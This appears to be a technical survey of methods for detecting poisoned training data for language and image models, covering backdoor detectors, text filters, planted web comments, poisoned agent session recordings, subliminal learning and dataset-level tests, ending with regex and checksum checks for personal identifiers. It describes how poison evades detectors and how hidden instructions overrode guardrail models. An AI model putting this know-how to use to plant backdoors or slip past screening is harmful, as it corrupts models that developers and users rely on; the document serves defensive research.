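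Newer detectors have caught Qi's attacks fairly well. Gao and colleagues tested one of the attacks with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Telltale found 95.33% of the poison with a false positive rate of 1.97%, confusion training found 93.45% with 4.90%, and ASSET found 65.34% with 24.61%. FLARE found 92.10% of the poison from a related attack, with a false positive rate of 1.05%.

These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because Qi and colleagues designed the attacks to evade older detectors. An attacker who knew about Telltale could try to make the losses on poisoned records follow the same pattern as those on clean ones, and neither paper tests an attack built to evade its own detector in this way. Making poisoned records blend in with clean ones does seem to make an attack less effective. The attack that Gao and colleagues tried worked 73.8% of the time, compared with more than 99%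 for a plain white square.

### Images with captions

Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine one class at a time, but a picture with a free-text caption has no class. Models such as CLIP learn instead to match each picture with its own caption. In 2025, Hanxun Huang and colleagues reported that an attacker could poison 0.01% of such a model's training data and succeed almost every time.

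They found that existing detectors failed on this kind of data but an older, simpler method worked. In the model's representations, poisoned pairs had far fewer records near them than clean pairs did, so they compared how crowded each record's neighbourhood was with how crowded its neighbours' were. FLARE does roughly the opposite and looks for a tight cluster. Screening all of CC3M took 15 minutes on four GPUs.

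The search also found a backdoor that was already in CC3M, apparently by accident. Those records are not poison if the definition requires intent, but a maintainer would probably still want to remove them.

### Clean datasets and rare poison

Most datasets probably contain no deliberate poison, in which case every flag is a false alarm. On a clean copy of CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues found that ASSET flagged 37.02% of the pictures, confusion training 6.59% and Telltale 1.24%. Hou and colleagues measured 7.31% for activation clustering and 0.01% for FLARE. On a more varied set of photographs, the rates rose to 2.89% for FLARE and 18.65% for confusion training.

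ASSET does badly here because it is designed on the assumption that the data contain poison. Any method that always divides the data in two has the same problem. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN in Telltale with a method that had to produce two groups, Telltale flagged 50.97% of a clean dataset. The spectral signatures method removes a fixed number of records whatever the data contain.

ASSET flagged about the same share of clean pictures in the clean dataset as in one of the poisoned ones, so the number of flags alone does not show whether a dataset is poisoned. A maintainer with a trusted dataset of the same kind can run the detector on that first, and treat only clearly more flags in the new dataset as evidence of poison.

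When poison is rare, most of the flagged records can be clean even if the false positive rate is low. The rarest poison Telltale was tested on, Narcissus, made up 25 of 50,000 pictures. In one test, Telltale found 24 of them but also flagged about 305 clean pictures, a false positive rate of 0.61%, so its precision was about 7%. One person could check those 329 pictures in an afternoon, but in a web crawl with one poisoned document in a million, the poison would be 500 times rarer and the dataset thousands of times larger.

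Esfandiari and colleagues went lower still:

| Data | Poison share | Attack works | Test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.57% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 68.95% | 48.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01% | 87.77% | 27.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.002% | 1.54% | 99.7% |

The test missed nearly all the poisoned pictures in the last row, but this does little harm because the attack hardly worked. The second row is more worrying, because the attack usually succeeded and the test missed about half of the poisoned pictures. The listed shares also understate how many different pictures were poisoned, because the team chose new pictures to alter on each pass through the data. At 0.002%, or about one picture per pass, the CIFAR-10 model could have seen some 200 different poisoned pictures over 200 passes. A fixed dataset with a single poisoned picture would be a much harder test for the detector,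 though the attack would probably also be much weaker.

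## Finding poison by reading the text

Few maintainers have the resources to train a proxy model on a whole web crawl. Checks on the text itself take less compute, and many maintainers already run some of them to remove duplicates and junk. But these checks miss much of the poison, because they rely on signs in the wording that it doesn't have.

| Check | What it looks for | Cost for a million records | What gets past it |
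|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate search | Records that share most of their wording | Low, with no language model | Reworded copies, or one short passage on many different pages |
| Word frequencies | Words or phrases that are oddly common | Low, one counting pass | Triggers and claims in everyday words |
| Perplexity | Text that a language model finds surprising | Under a day for whole records, about 8 days line by line | Fluent writing |
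| Anomaly detector on embeddings | Records whose content is unlike the rest | One pass of a language model over each record | Poison on the same subject as the clean data |
| Static analysis | Known unsafe patterns in code | Low, with no language model | Flaws that no rule covers, and poison that is not a flaw |
| LLM judge | Whatever its instructions describe | Nearly a billion tokens to read | Records that are harmless on their own |

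The perplexity costs are rough estimates for short computer programs on two consumer graphics cards. The judge figure assumes pages of the average length in the Olmo 3 pool. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content.

Near-duplicate search can catch a document that an attacker publishes many times, even with small edits. But it compares whole records, so it would miss the same comment posted under a thousand different articles. Word counts could pick up that repetition if the comment contained an unusual name. They work less well against the poison that Hu and colleagues describe, which states the link between trigger and action as a fact in ordinary prose. If the trigger is also an everyday phrase, there is no rare string to count.

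### Perplexity and fluent poison

To compute perplexity, a language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability, p, to each token that actually comes next. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_t) / t)

If every token had a probability of 1 in 8, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Random characters have far higher perplexity than normal prose, so a perplexity filter easily removes gibberish.

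Fluent poison can have lower perplexity than clean text. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) tested model-written answers that promoted an invented company, Gibble. Their average perplexity was 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean answers, so a filter for high perplexity would have tended to remove the clean answers first. A filter for low perplexity would catch more of the poison but would also remove a lot of clear, conventional writing. A toxicity detector scored both kinds of answer at 0%. Another tool, which measures attitudes towards groups of people, rated 61.4% of the clean answers negative but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones.

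Counting words might have revealed "Gibble", but the researchers also used poison that has no fixed phrase to count. They poisoned summaries of recipe reviews so that a model learned to suggest meat dishes, which it did in 46.8% of its answers.

Fine-tuning loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was no more useful in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025). The poison taught a model to refuse certain requests, and refusals are easy to learn. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would.

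### How planted comments get through quality filters

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study from July 2026, follows planted comments through the process that turns web pages into training data. The researchers took saved pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the data-processing tools used for Olmo 3. They did not post anything on real websites.

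| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The final 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 pool. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. The real number may be higher, because only about 23% of the pages with comments allow posting without an account, and some sites block automated posts in ways a saved page does not show.

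The three filters together removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Used as a poison detector, the filters would have a false positive rate of 92.8% on pages with ordinary comments.

The filters fail as detectors because they score whole pages, and a short comment barely changes a page's score. They also don't check whether a claim is true, and a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed them all. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, they did not survive significantly more often. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem with fine-tuning data, where the remaining examples can weaken a model's safeguards even after a developer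 selects high-quality examples and removes harmful ones.

To measure the effect on a model, the July study trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing comments that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. These are the results for the largest model:

| Poisoned share of tokens | Prefers the favoured brand, raw model | After fine-tuning on clean data |
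|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest dose changed the raw model's preferences, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The remaining differences could be due to chance, since the team used only 20 test questions for each pair of brands. The study shows that planted comments can reach training data and influence a raw model, but it is weak evidence that they influence a finished assistant.

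Having a model rewrite web pages removes only some of the poison. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the poisoned pages, 65.3% of the brand claims survived, but only 1.2% of the gibberish passages with their trigger did. A maintainer worried about planted opinions could instead separate comments from the main text, then filter or drop the comments. Comparing a page with an earlier crawl also shows which comments are new.

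### A test on crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to inspect much more closely, but closer inspection does not help much if the poison resembles the other records. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied poison that makes a model more likely to repeat questions contributed by other users. Fifty poisoned records raised the share of questions that one model reproduced almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84%.

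A screening test published in September 2026 mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 clean maths problems. Three anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, examined the instruction, the response, or both, and flagged the most unusual 2%. An LLM judge also checked whether each record suited the task, answered the request, and was free of harmful or private content.

The results are given as F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

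F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and detection rate are both high. The best setting, CVDD on the responses, had a precision of 36.9% and a detection rate of 38.8%, for an F1 of 0.378. Five of the nine anomaly-detector settings found no poison. The judge's F1 was 0.024, lower than the roughly 0.04 that flagging every record would give. The judge flagged 4.1% of the poisoned records and, as calculated from its precision, about 4.6% of the clean ones.

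F1 also depends on the share of records that are poisoned, because precision does. If poison made up one record in 10,000 instead of about one in 50, CVDD's F1 would fall from 0.378 to about 0.006, even if its error rates stayed the same.

The poison may have been easier to find than these scores suggest, because a simple count of repeated instructions might have exposed it. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the anomaly detectors. DATE then found 40% of the poisoned instructions with a precision of 2%. Given how many records it flagged, that is possible only if it found two of five, so the 100 poisoned records seem to have shared just five instructions. An attacker could avoid detection by rewording the instructions, and a count could also flag clean datasets that repeat a question to collect several solutions.

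The judge's prompt also included a relevant rule that records should involve solving a problem, whereas the poisoned records involved writing a new one. Judges can also work in two stages, as in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), where the first stage describes the suspected poison and the second uses that description to filter records.

### Code

Some attackers use dead code, lines that have no effect on what a program does, as a trigger. ONION, a perplexity method designed for prose, looks for such triggers by removing one word at a time and checking whether the rest becomes more predictable. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents DEPA, which removes whole lines instead and flags a line whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's average.

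With 5% of programs poisoned, DEPA had an average F1 of 0.28, and versions of ONION had between 0.09 and 0.14. Flagging every program would score about 0.10, so ONION was of little use here. DEPA's threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the average probably explains much of its low score. On a bell curve, about 7% of values exceed that threshold, so a clean ten-line program would have roughly an even chance of having at least one flagged line.

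Removing lines instead of words also takes much less computing. At the published speeds, DEPA would need about 8 days to check a million short programs, while ONION with the same language model would need 187 days. Attackers can still adapt, and DEPA's F1 fell to 0.19 when the researchers tuned the dead code to evade it.

A static analyser searches code for known unsafe patterns without running it. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested one called Semgrep on poison that had no trigger. The poisoned records were insecure programs that did the same job as the secure ones they replaced. Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned programs in a dataset of 1,200 and raised 80 false alarms, for a precision of 30%.

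On the clean dataset, Semgrep raised 91 false alarms. After Improta replaced 240 secure programs with insecure ones, 38 remained. Those 240 programs had therefore caused 53 of the false alarms, a false positive rate of 22%, compared with 4% for the rest. Semgrep seems to flag code partly because its task is security-sensitive, even when the code performs the task safely.

Semgrep still did better than the methods that examine a proxy model's representations. With 20% of the programs poisoned, its F1 was 0.70, while neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering exceeded 0.40. Semgrep does not distinguish planted flaws from accidental ones, but a maintainer may want to remove both. It is unlikely to detect poison that introduces no flaw, such as the working code in *Train in Vain*.

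### When the poison is visible

Text screening works well when poison looks odd. The poisoned text in *Winter Soldier* (2025) was not disguised, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it low quality.

Screening can also work when a poisoned record contradicts itself. In a summarisation dataset, each record contains a document and its summary, so a program can compare the two. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (June 2026), Thota and Nilizadeh poisoned such datasets by altering the summaries. Some altered summaries reversed the document's tone or changed a fact, and others added toxic language or slanted the description of a social group. The researchers used four checks, which compared the tone of the two texts, measured whether the document supported the summary, looked for toxic language with a safety model, and counted negative descriptions of each group.

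They ran these checks only on the 20% of records with the greatest estimated influence on a model trained on the data, so their method doesn't rely on the text alone. Estimating influence on datasets of up to 30,000 records took 14 minutes for smaller models and about three hours for larger ones. At those speeds, a million records would take at least eight hours for the smaller models and four days for the larger ones.

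With 10% of the data poisoned, the most influential fifth contained 71% to 86% of the poison, and 86% to 96% of the flagged records were poisoned. The paper also reports a recall of 84% to 94%. This cannot be a share of all the poison, because the checks cover only the most influential fifth. If it is the share of the poison in that fifth that was flagged, the method found about 60% to 80% of all the poison, with a false positive rate of 0.4% to 1.1%. CVDD's best setting on the maths problems found 39% of the poison, with a false positive rate of about 1.3%.

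The summarisation checks probably found more because the evidence was in the record, where a reader can compare the summary with the document and notice a changed date. A comment praising Citroën or a request for a maths problem gives a reader nothing to compare it with, and many honest people write the same things.

The advantage shrinks if an attacker avoids the most influential records. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison evenly across records of high, medium and low influence, their reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and much of the poison would not have reached the text checks. Checking the top half of the data instead of the top fifth would cover at least 87% of the poison in the standard attacks, but tripled the false positives.

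### Recorded agent sessions

Recordings of AI agents are harder to screen because a harmful step can look normal by itself. A session may contain dozens of actions, only one of which sends a customer's details to an outside server. Agents often have good reasons to contact outside servers, so a detector has to check each action against what the user asked for and what the agent had just read.

Boisvert and colleagues screened poisoned sessions with four guardrail models, which developers train to flag unsafe content. Some sessions came from agents browsing websites and others from agents using a shop's software tools. The researchers either edited the recordings directly or hid instructions in what the agent read. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate:

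| Guardrail | Web, edited | Web, hidden instructions | Tools, edited | Tools, hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 69.3% / 0% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

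AprielGuard's 69.3% was the only good result, and it came from recordings that still contained the hidden instructions, so there was suspicious text to find. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean tool sessions because they included customers' addresses and card numbers, which are normal in a shop.

Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard found a little of the poison in the edited web sessions but none in the sessions with hidden instructions. Boisvert and colleagues think the hidden instructions overrode the guardrails' own instructions. The same could happen to any LLM judge that reads untrusted records. Furukawa and Oprea used a judge prompt with an explicit instruction to ignore any instructions inside a record.

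None of the guardrails removed enough poison to stop the attack. AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web records, and in the experiments with edited sessions, the backdoor began to appear at 225 poisoned records. In the tool sessions, the backdoor worked 1% of the time with 80 poisoned records and 97% of the time with 100. A detector would therefore have to find at least 60% of the 200 poisoned tool sessions to make the backdoor nearly useless, but the best one found 20.8%.

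A detector that examines each step in context might do better. *StepShield* (2026) provides 9,429 recorded sessions of coding agents for testing such a detector. It marks the step at which each rogue session goes wrong and pairs that session with a clean one for the same task. About 8% of the sessions in the main test set are rogue.

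## Poison that no single record reveals

In some poisoned datasets, every record is harmless on its own, and the poison is a slight skew across thousands of them. This differs from a rogue agent session, which contains at least one step that a careful reader could object to.

The best-known example is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often, though its training data never mentioned them. Worse traits, including a general tendency to misbehave, spread the same way. They also proved that a small enough training step on any teacher output moves the student towards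 the teacher, provided both started as the same model.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) passed on animal preferences through eight kinds of text, including lists of minerals and news summaries. The strength of the effect varied unpredictably. For example, the summaries passed on a love of whales nearly every time but never passed on a love of giraffes.

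### A tilt too small to see in one record

An instruction to love owls slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this with a *preference gap*:

gap = ln P(record, given the owl instruction) − ln P(record, given a neutral instruction)

The average gap over everything the teacher might write cannot be negative, because it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average is zero only if the instruction does not change the teacher's output probabilities. A single record can still have a negative gap if an unbiased model would have been more likely than the teacher to write it.

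A single record's gap hardly predicted how one training step on that record would change the student, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. The team then sorted the records into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated with its student's drift towards the trait at 0.77 to 0.85. Group averages usually correlate better than single records because much of the noise cancels out, and something similar happens when a model trains on many records.

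Suppose, for illustration, that poisoned records score 0.1 standard deviations higher than clean ones on average, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 5% of clean records would flag about 6% of poisoned ones, so it would be almost useless for screening. But if a maintainer compared the averages of 10,000 poisoned and 10,000 clean records, the difference would be about seven times its standard error. The maintainer could be sure that the dataset's scores were shifted without being able to identify any individual poisoned record.

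But the maintainer has to know about the owls to compute the gap. Reading the numbers is unlikely to help, because they may have no meaningful connection with owls. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's parameters before using it as both teacher and student. The effect grew 1.9-fold in one model and 1.3-fold in another, whereas the noise should have weakened it if the model had linked owls to certain numbers through their meaning. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the link is largely an accident of the particular network. That would also explain why a student built on a different model usually picks up much less.

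### Why record-by-record checks can fail in principle

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models often check each record a customer submits. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed that a customer can get dangerous knowledge past such checks using only harmless records. Most answers can be worded in several ways, and the choice of wording can carry information. Each record is text the model could have written before fine-tuning, so none looks odd or has high perplexity.

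If an honest contributor could have written every record in a poisoned dataset, a detector that examines one record at a time cannot tell the poison from honest data, because they differ only in the pattern across records. Comparing datasets might still reveal that difference. Khaddaj and colleagues made a stronger argument, that even the complete dataset cannot show whether a feature was planted.

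How well single-record checks work also depends on what the detector knows. *Phantom Transfer* rebuilt two of these attacks with harmless quiz questions and told an LLM judge the code that the wording followed. The judge removed all 1,035 coded records and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. A real maintainer would not have the code, and even with it, the judge would presumably also flag an honest record that happened to use the same wording.

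An attacker may only need to select existing records, not write new ones. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied subsets of a public dataset of answer pairs, in which one answer is marked as better. Each subset held 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs, selected to encourage either flattery or malice. The selected pairs looked unrelated to the trait, but training on them still strengthened it, even in unrelated models. Checking each record's content or history would find nothing wrong, because every record is genuine.

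### What ordinary filters caught

*Phantom Transfer*, a study from February 2026, tested filters on datasets that covertly made models favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers first confirmed that the filters worked on ordinary poison containing a fixed trigger phrase. The table gives the share of records flagged:

| Data | Word-frequency filter | LLM judge |
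|---|---|---|
| Poison with a fixed trigger phrase | 100% | 100% |
| Covert poison, filter not told about it | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Covert poison, filter told about it | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean data, filter not told about any attack | 3.6% | 7.8% |

"Told about it" means the judge received a full description of the attack and its target, and the word-frequency filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison. Neither had much effect. The word-frequency filter mostly picked out quirks such as the formatting of computer code. Without the description, the judge flagged a smaller share of the covert records than of the clean ones. It chose its own suspicious themes after reading 1,000 records from each dataset, so its standard varied between datasets.

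The filtering also did little to protect the models. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers after training on the pro-Reagan data with a random tenth removed, and in 64% after the informed judge had filtered the data. When another model reworded every answer in the training data, the rate fell to 60%, and in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini it fell from 78% to 24%. But for the United Kingdom, rewording seemed to raise the smaller model's rate from 36% to 52%. Each rate comes from only 50 questions, so differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance.

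Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE did not stop the attack either. However, the researchers ran them on embeddings from a general-purpose text model, and these methods work best with a proxy trained on the suspect data. The researchers also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, which no maintainer would have. It correctly identified which of five kinds of data it was given about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and filtering with it stopped only the pro-Stalin attack.

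### Tracing the trait back to records

*Data attribution* starts from a behaviour and estimates how much each training record contributed to it. Training on a record pushes the model's parameters in some direction, the gradient. If the same push would also make the model more likely to say "owl", the record gets a high score. In the more careful versions,

influence = g(record)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(behaviour)

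where g is a gradient and H corrects for how sharply the loss changes in each direction.

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (September 2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tested three versions of data attribution on three models, with three animals for each. They trained one student on the highest-scoring tenth of the data and another on the lowest-scoring tenth, then divided the difference in behaviour by the effect of the full dataset. A result of 0 means the scores did not help, and 1 means the two students differed by as much as training on the full dataset changed the model. With the best version, EK-FAC, scoring single tokens gave results between 0.25 and 1.30 in all nine cases. Scoring whole records was less reliable, and in three of the nine cases the result was indistinguishable from zero.

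Whole records probably did worse than individual tokens because only about a tenth of the tokens carry the trait, and averaging over a record hides their effect. This is awkward for maintainers, who normally remove whole records. They could publish a list of tokens to ignore, but every user would have to apply it. Attribution also requires a model already trained on the suspect data and a known trait to trace. A rival method, which usually worked better on tokens, identifies places where teachers with different biases would have written different things, so it also needs those other teachers.

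### Comparing whole datasets

Other detectors test only whether the dataset as a whole is skewed, without identifying the bad records. Hadley and Gultepe ran 512 suspect records and 512 clean ones through an untrained student and compared its average internal activity on the two sets. They found no trace of the trait. Average gradients on the suspect records pointed partly towards the right animal, but only when the teacher's bias came from *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. The gradients revealed nothing when the bias came from a written instruction. Even the partial success required a list of candidate animals to compare with.

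Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's internal activity over the whole dataset, add that average to the untrained model while asking it questions, and see whether its answers change. This took 450 seconds where training took about 1,700 to 2,500. Keyword searches and an LLM judge detected none of these traits. The table shows how often one model named each favourite:

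| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The prediction got the direction right in three cases but was badly wrong about New York. Ordinary training data also reduced the preference for New York, to 0.8%. The team tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A maintainer could not choose the best strength without already knowing the answer, and would also have to think of asking about pandas.

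SALVE, the method of Hu, Koyejo and Potts, needs no list of suspects and no clean data. It assumes that somebody gave the teacher an instruction, and tries to recover it. For any candidate instruction s,

average loss with s = constant + divergence between the true instruction's answers and those under s

The divergence is zero for the true instruction, so no other instruction can fit the data better. Searching through all possible sentences is impossible, so SALVE takes a detour:

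1. Use gradients to find a string of numbers that works like an instruction and makes the dataset as predictable as possible.
2. Ask the model to put this string into words.
3. Build up the description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

When teacher models were told to love an animal and then wrote lists of numbers, SALVE named the animal from those lists in 18 of 20 runs. A closely related method named it in 17, and seven other methods of searching for an instruction never did. But when the bias came from steering the teacher instead of instructing it, SALVE succeeded in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, it found a description that named the animal but discarded it because a blander one fitted the data better.

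SALVE also worked on the selected answer pairs. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three runs produced a description from which another model could usually guess the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always gave bland descriptions, which suggests that SALVE may raise few false alarms. However, the descriptions can include invented details. One from the flattery data included unrelated material about carbohydrates, and a maintainer who did not know the trait would have to work out which part to believe.

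### Looking for what several datasets share

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues presented STIFLE, which looks for a trait across several datasets written by the same teacher. It fine-tunes the same starting model on each dataset and records how the parameters change. A trait should alter them by about the same amount every time, whereas skills should vary with the task. STIFLE therefore favours changes with a large average and a small variance. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

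| Part of the change | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average | Variance | Average / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10.7 | 0.56 |
| Trait | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |

The average change for the skill is six times as large as for the trait, but dividing each average by its variance makes the trait about 89 times as large as the skill. With many parameters, the equivalent step is to multiply the average change by the inverse of a covariance matrix.

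The team tested this on ten tasks. Each time, they used nine tasks to find the trait, then removed it from a model trained on the tenth. In every case they reported, some strength of removal eliminated the animal preference without hurting performance on the task. To find out what the trait was, they exaggerated it until the model mentioned the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is.

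This last step is essential because STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. All the tests used one 7-billion-parameter model and the same instruction for every dataset. The team did not test a trait that appears only with a trigger, which would violate the consistency assumption. The result also applies to a source as a whole and does not identify particular records.

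| Method | What it judges | Clean reference set | Must know or guess the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Tokens or records | No | Yes |
| Average activity | Whole dataset | Yes | Yes |
| Average gradients | Whole dataset | No | Yes |
| Predicting answers from average activity | Whole dataset | Useful for setting a threshold | Yes |
| SALVE | Whole dataset | No | No |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher | No | No |

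### Datasets with many contributors

Most of these experiments used datasets in which every record was poisoned. When *Phantom Transfer* mixed in clean records, the effect depended on the poisoned share. At 40% poisoned, a set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues found instead that the number of poisoned records mattered and the share hardly did. The *Phantom Transfer* evidence is thinner, since it comes from one model and one target, but Hu, Koyejo and Potts also found that the student's preference weakened as they replaced biased number lists with unbiased ones.

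If this holds generally, honest contributors' records protect a dataset against covert traits but not against backdoors. Someone who supplies 5% of the records would probably have little success planting a covert trait. Human reviewers might also notice poison that the filters missed. *Phantom Transfer* describes its records as looking harmless but includes no formal test with human reviewers. The answers were unusually short, which would stand out in many datasets.

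Mixing makes detection harder too. When the number lists were diluted, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same share of poisoned lists at which the student began to prefer it, so the doses it misses should mostly be ones that have little effect. With other detectors, a maintainer can undo the mixing by testing each contributor's records separately, if someone recorded who sent what. But results from small groups are noisy. If 20 people each contributed 500 records and one of them was dishonest, with the same tilt of 0.1 standard deviations as in the earlier example, that person's average would be about 2.2 standard errors above the average of the others. There would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one honest contributor scored as high. A high score therefore justifies asking that person for more records and testing again, but it doesn't justify expelling them.

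Contributors who all use the same model to write their answers may count as one source. A contributor who submits a selection from a larger public dataset is easier to check, because the records they left out serve as a reference set.

### Datasets written by one model

When a single model writes a whole dataset, every record can be poisoned, as in most of the experiments. Whoever controls the model or its instructions can bias all the records, and an unnoticed quirk of the model could spread the same way without an attacker.

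The risk is greatest for users who train a student from the same family as the teacher, but using a different model doesn't remove it. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models, yet the covert data in *Phantom Transfer* came from Google's Gemma 3 and still affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Training a proxy model on the dataset may also fail to reveal the poison. When Hu, Koyejo and Potts trained two Llama models on biased number lists in the usual way, the models barely changed. Both picked up the preference after small changes to the training method, such as adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt. So even if a maintainer's proxy shows no trait, a model that another user trains with a different method could still pick one up.

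SALVE works best on a dataset written by one model, because there may be a single instruction to recover. The maintainer needs to know which model wrote the text and have access to its parameters, or at least to those of a model that responds to the data in a similar way. If the same model has written several datasets, the maintainer can use STIFLE to look for what they share. A maintainer who is still planning the dataset could divide the writing among unrelated models. Any one model's quirks would then affect only part of the data, and the maintainer could compare that part with the rest.

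## Finding identifiers and credentials by pattern

Email addresses, phone numbers and API keys follow fixed formats, so a simple program can search for them without understanding the text. Poison has no such format, which is partly why it is hard to find. Pattern matching takes little enough computing power to run on a whole web crawl, and many maintainers of public datasets use no other privacy check. It works fairly well for email addresses, badly for phone numbers and hardly at all for names.

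### Regular expressions

A *regular expression*, or regex, is a short formula that describes which strings of characters a program should look for. This one finds US and Canadian phone numbers:

`\s\(?\d{3}\)?[-. ]?\d{3}[-. ]?\d{4}(?!\d)`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `\s` | A space or line break before the number |
| `\(?` and `\)?` | A bracket, if there is one |
| `\d{3}` and `\d{4}` | Three digits, four digits |
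| `[-. ]?` | A hyphen, full stop or space, if there is one |
| `(?!\d)` | No further digit afterwards |

One regular expression for US phone numbers finds both "(212) 555-0142" and "212.555.0142", but it also matches any ten-digit part number. It misses "Tel:212-555-0142" because there is no space before the number, and it misses most phone numbers from other countries.

The passport pattern published with *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web documents, is too loose. It accepts any run of 6 to 15 capital letters and digits, so it would match "LONDON" and "COVID19". The email pattern is too strict because it allows only one full stop after the @ sign, so it would miss an address such as anna@cs.example.ac.uk.

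Hardly any email pattern would match "anna at example dot org". People write their addresses this way to stop programs from collecting them, so a filter is most likely to miss the addresses of people who tried hardest to avoid being scraped.

### Checksums

Some identifiers contain a built-in test. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the other digits using the *Luhn algorithm*. To test a number, a program doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten. The method works for any length, so an invented eight-digit number is enough to show it:

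| Step | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Double every second digit | 8 | 9 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Subtract 9 if above 9 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The bottom row adds up to 50, so the number passes. The first seven digits contribute 44, and 6 is the only last digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten. Whatever the other digits are, exactly one last digit works, so one in ten random numbers passes.

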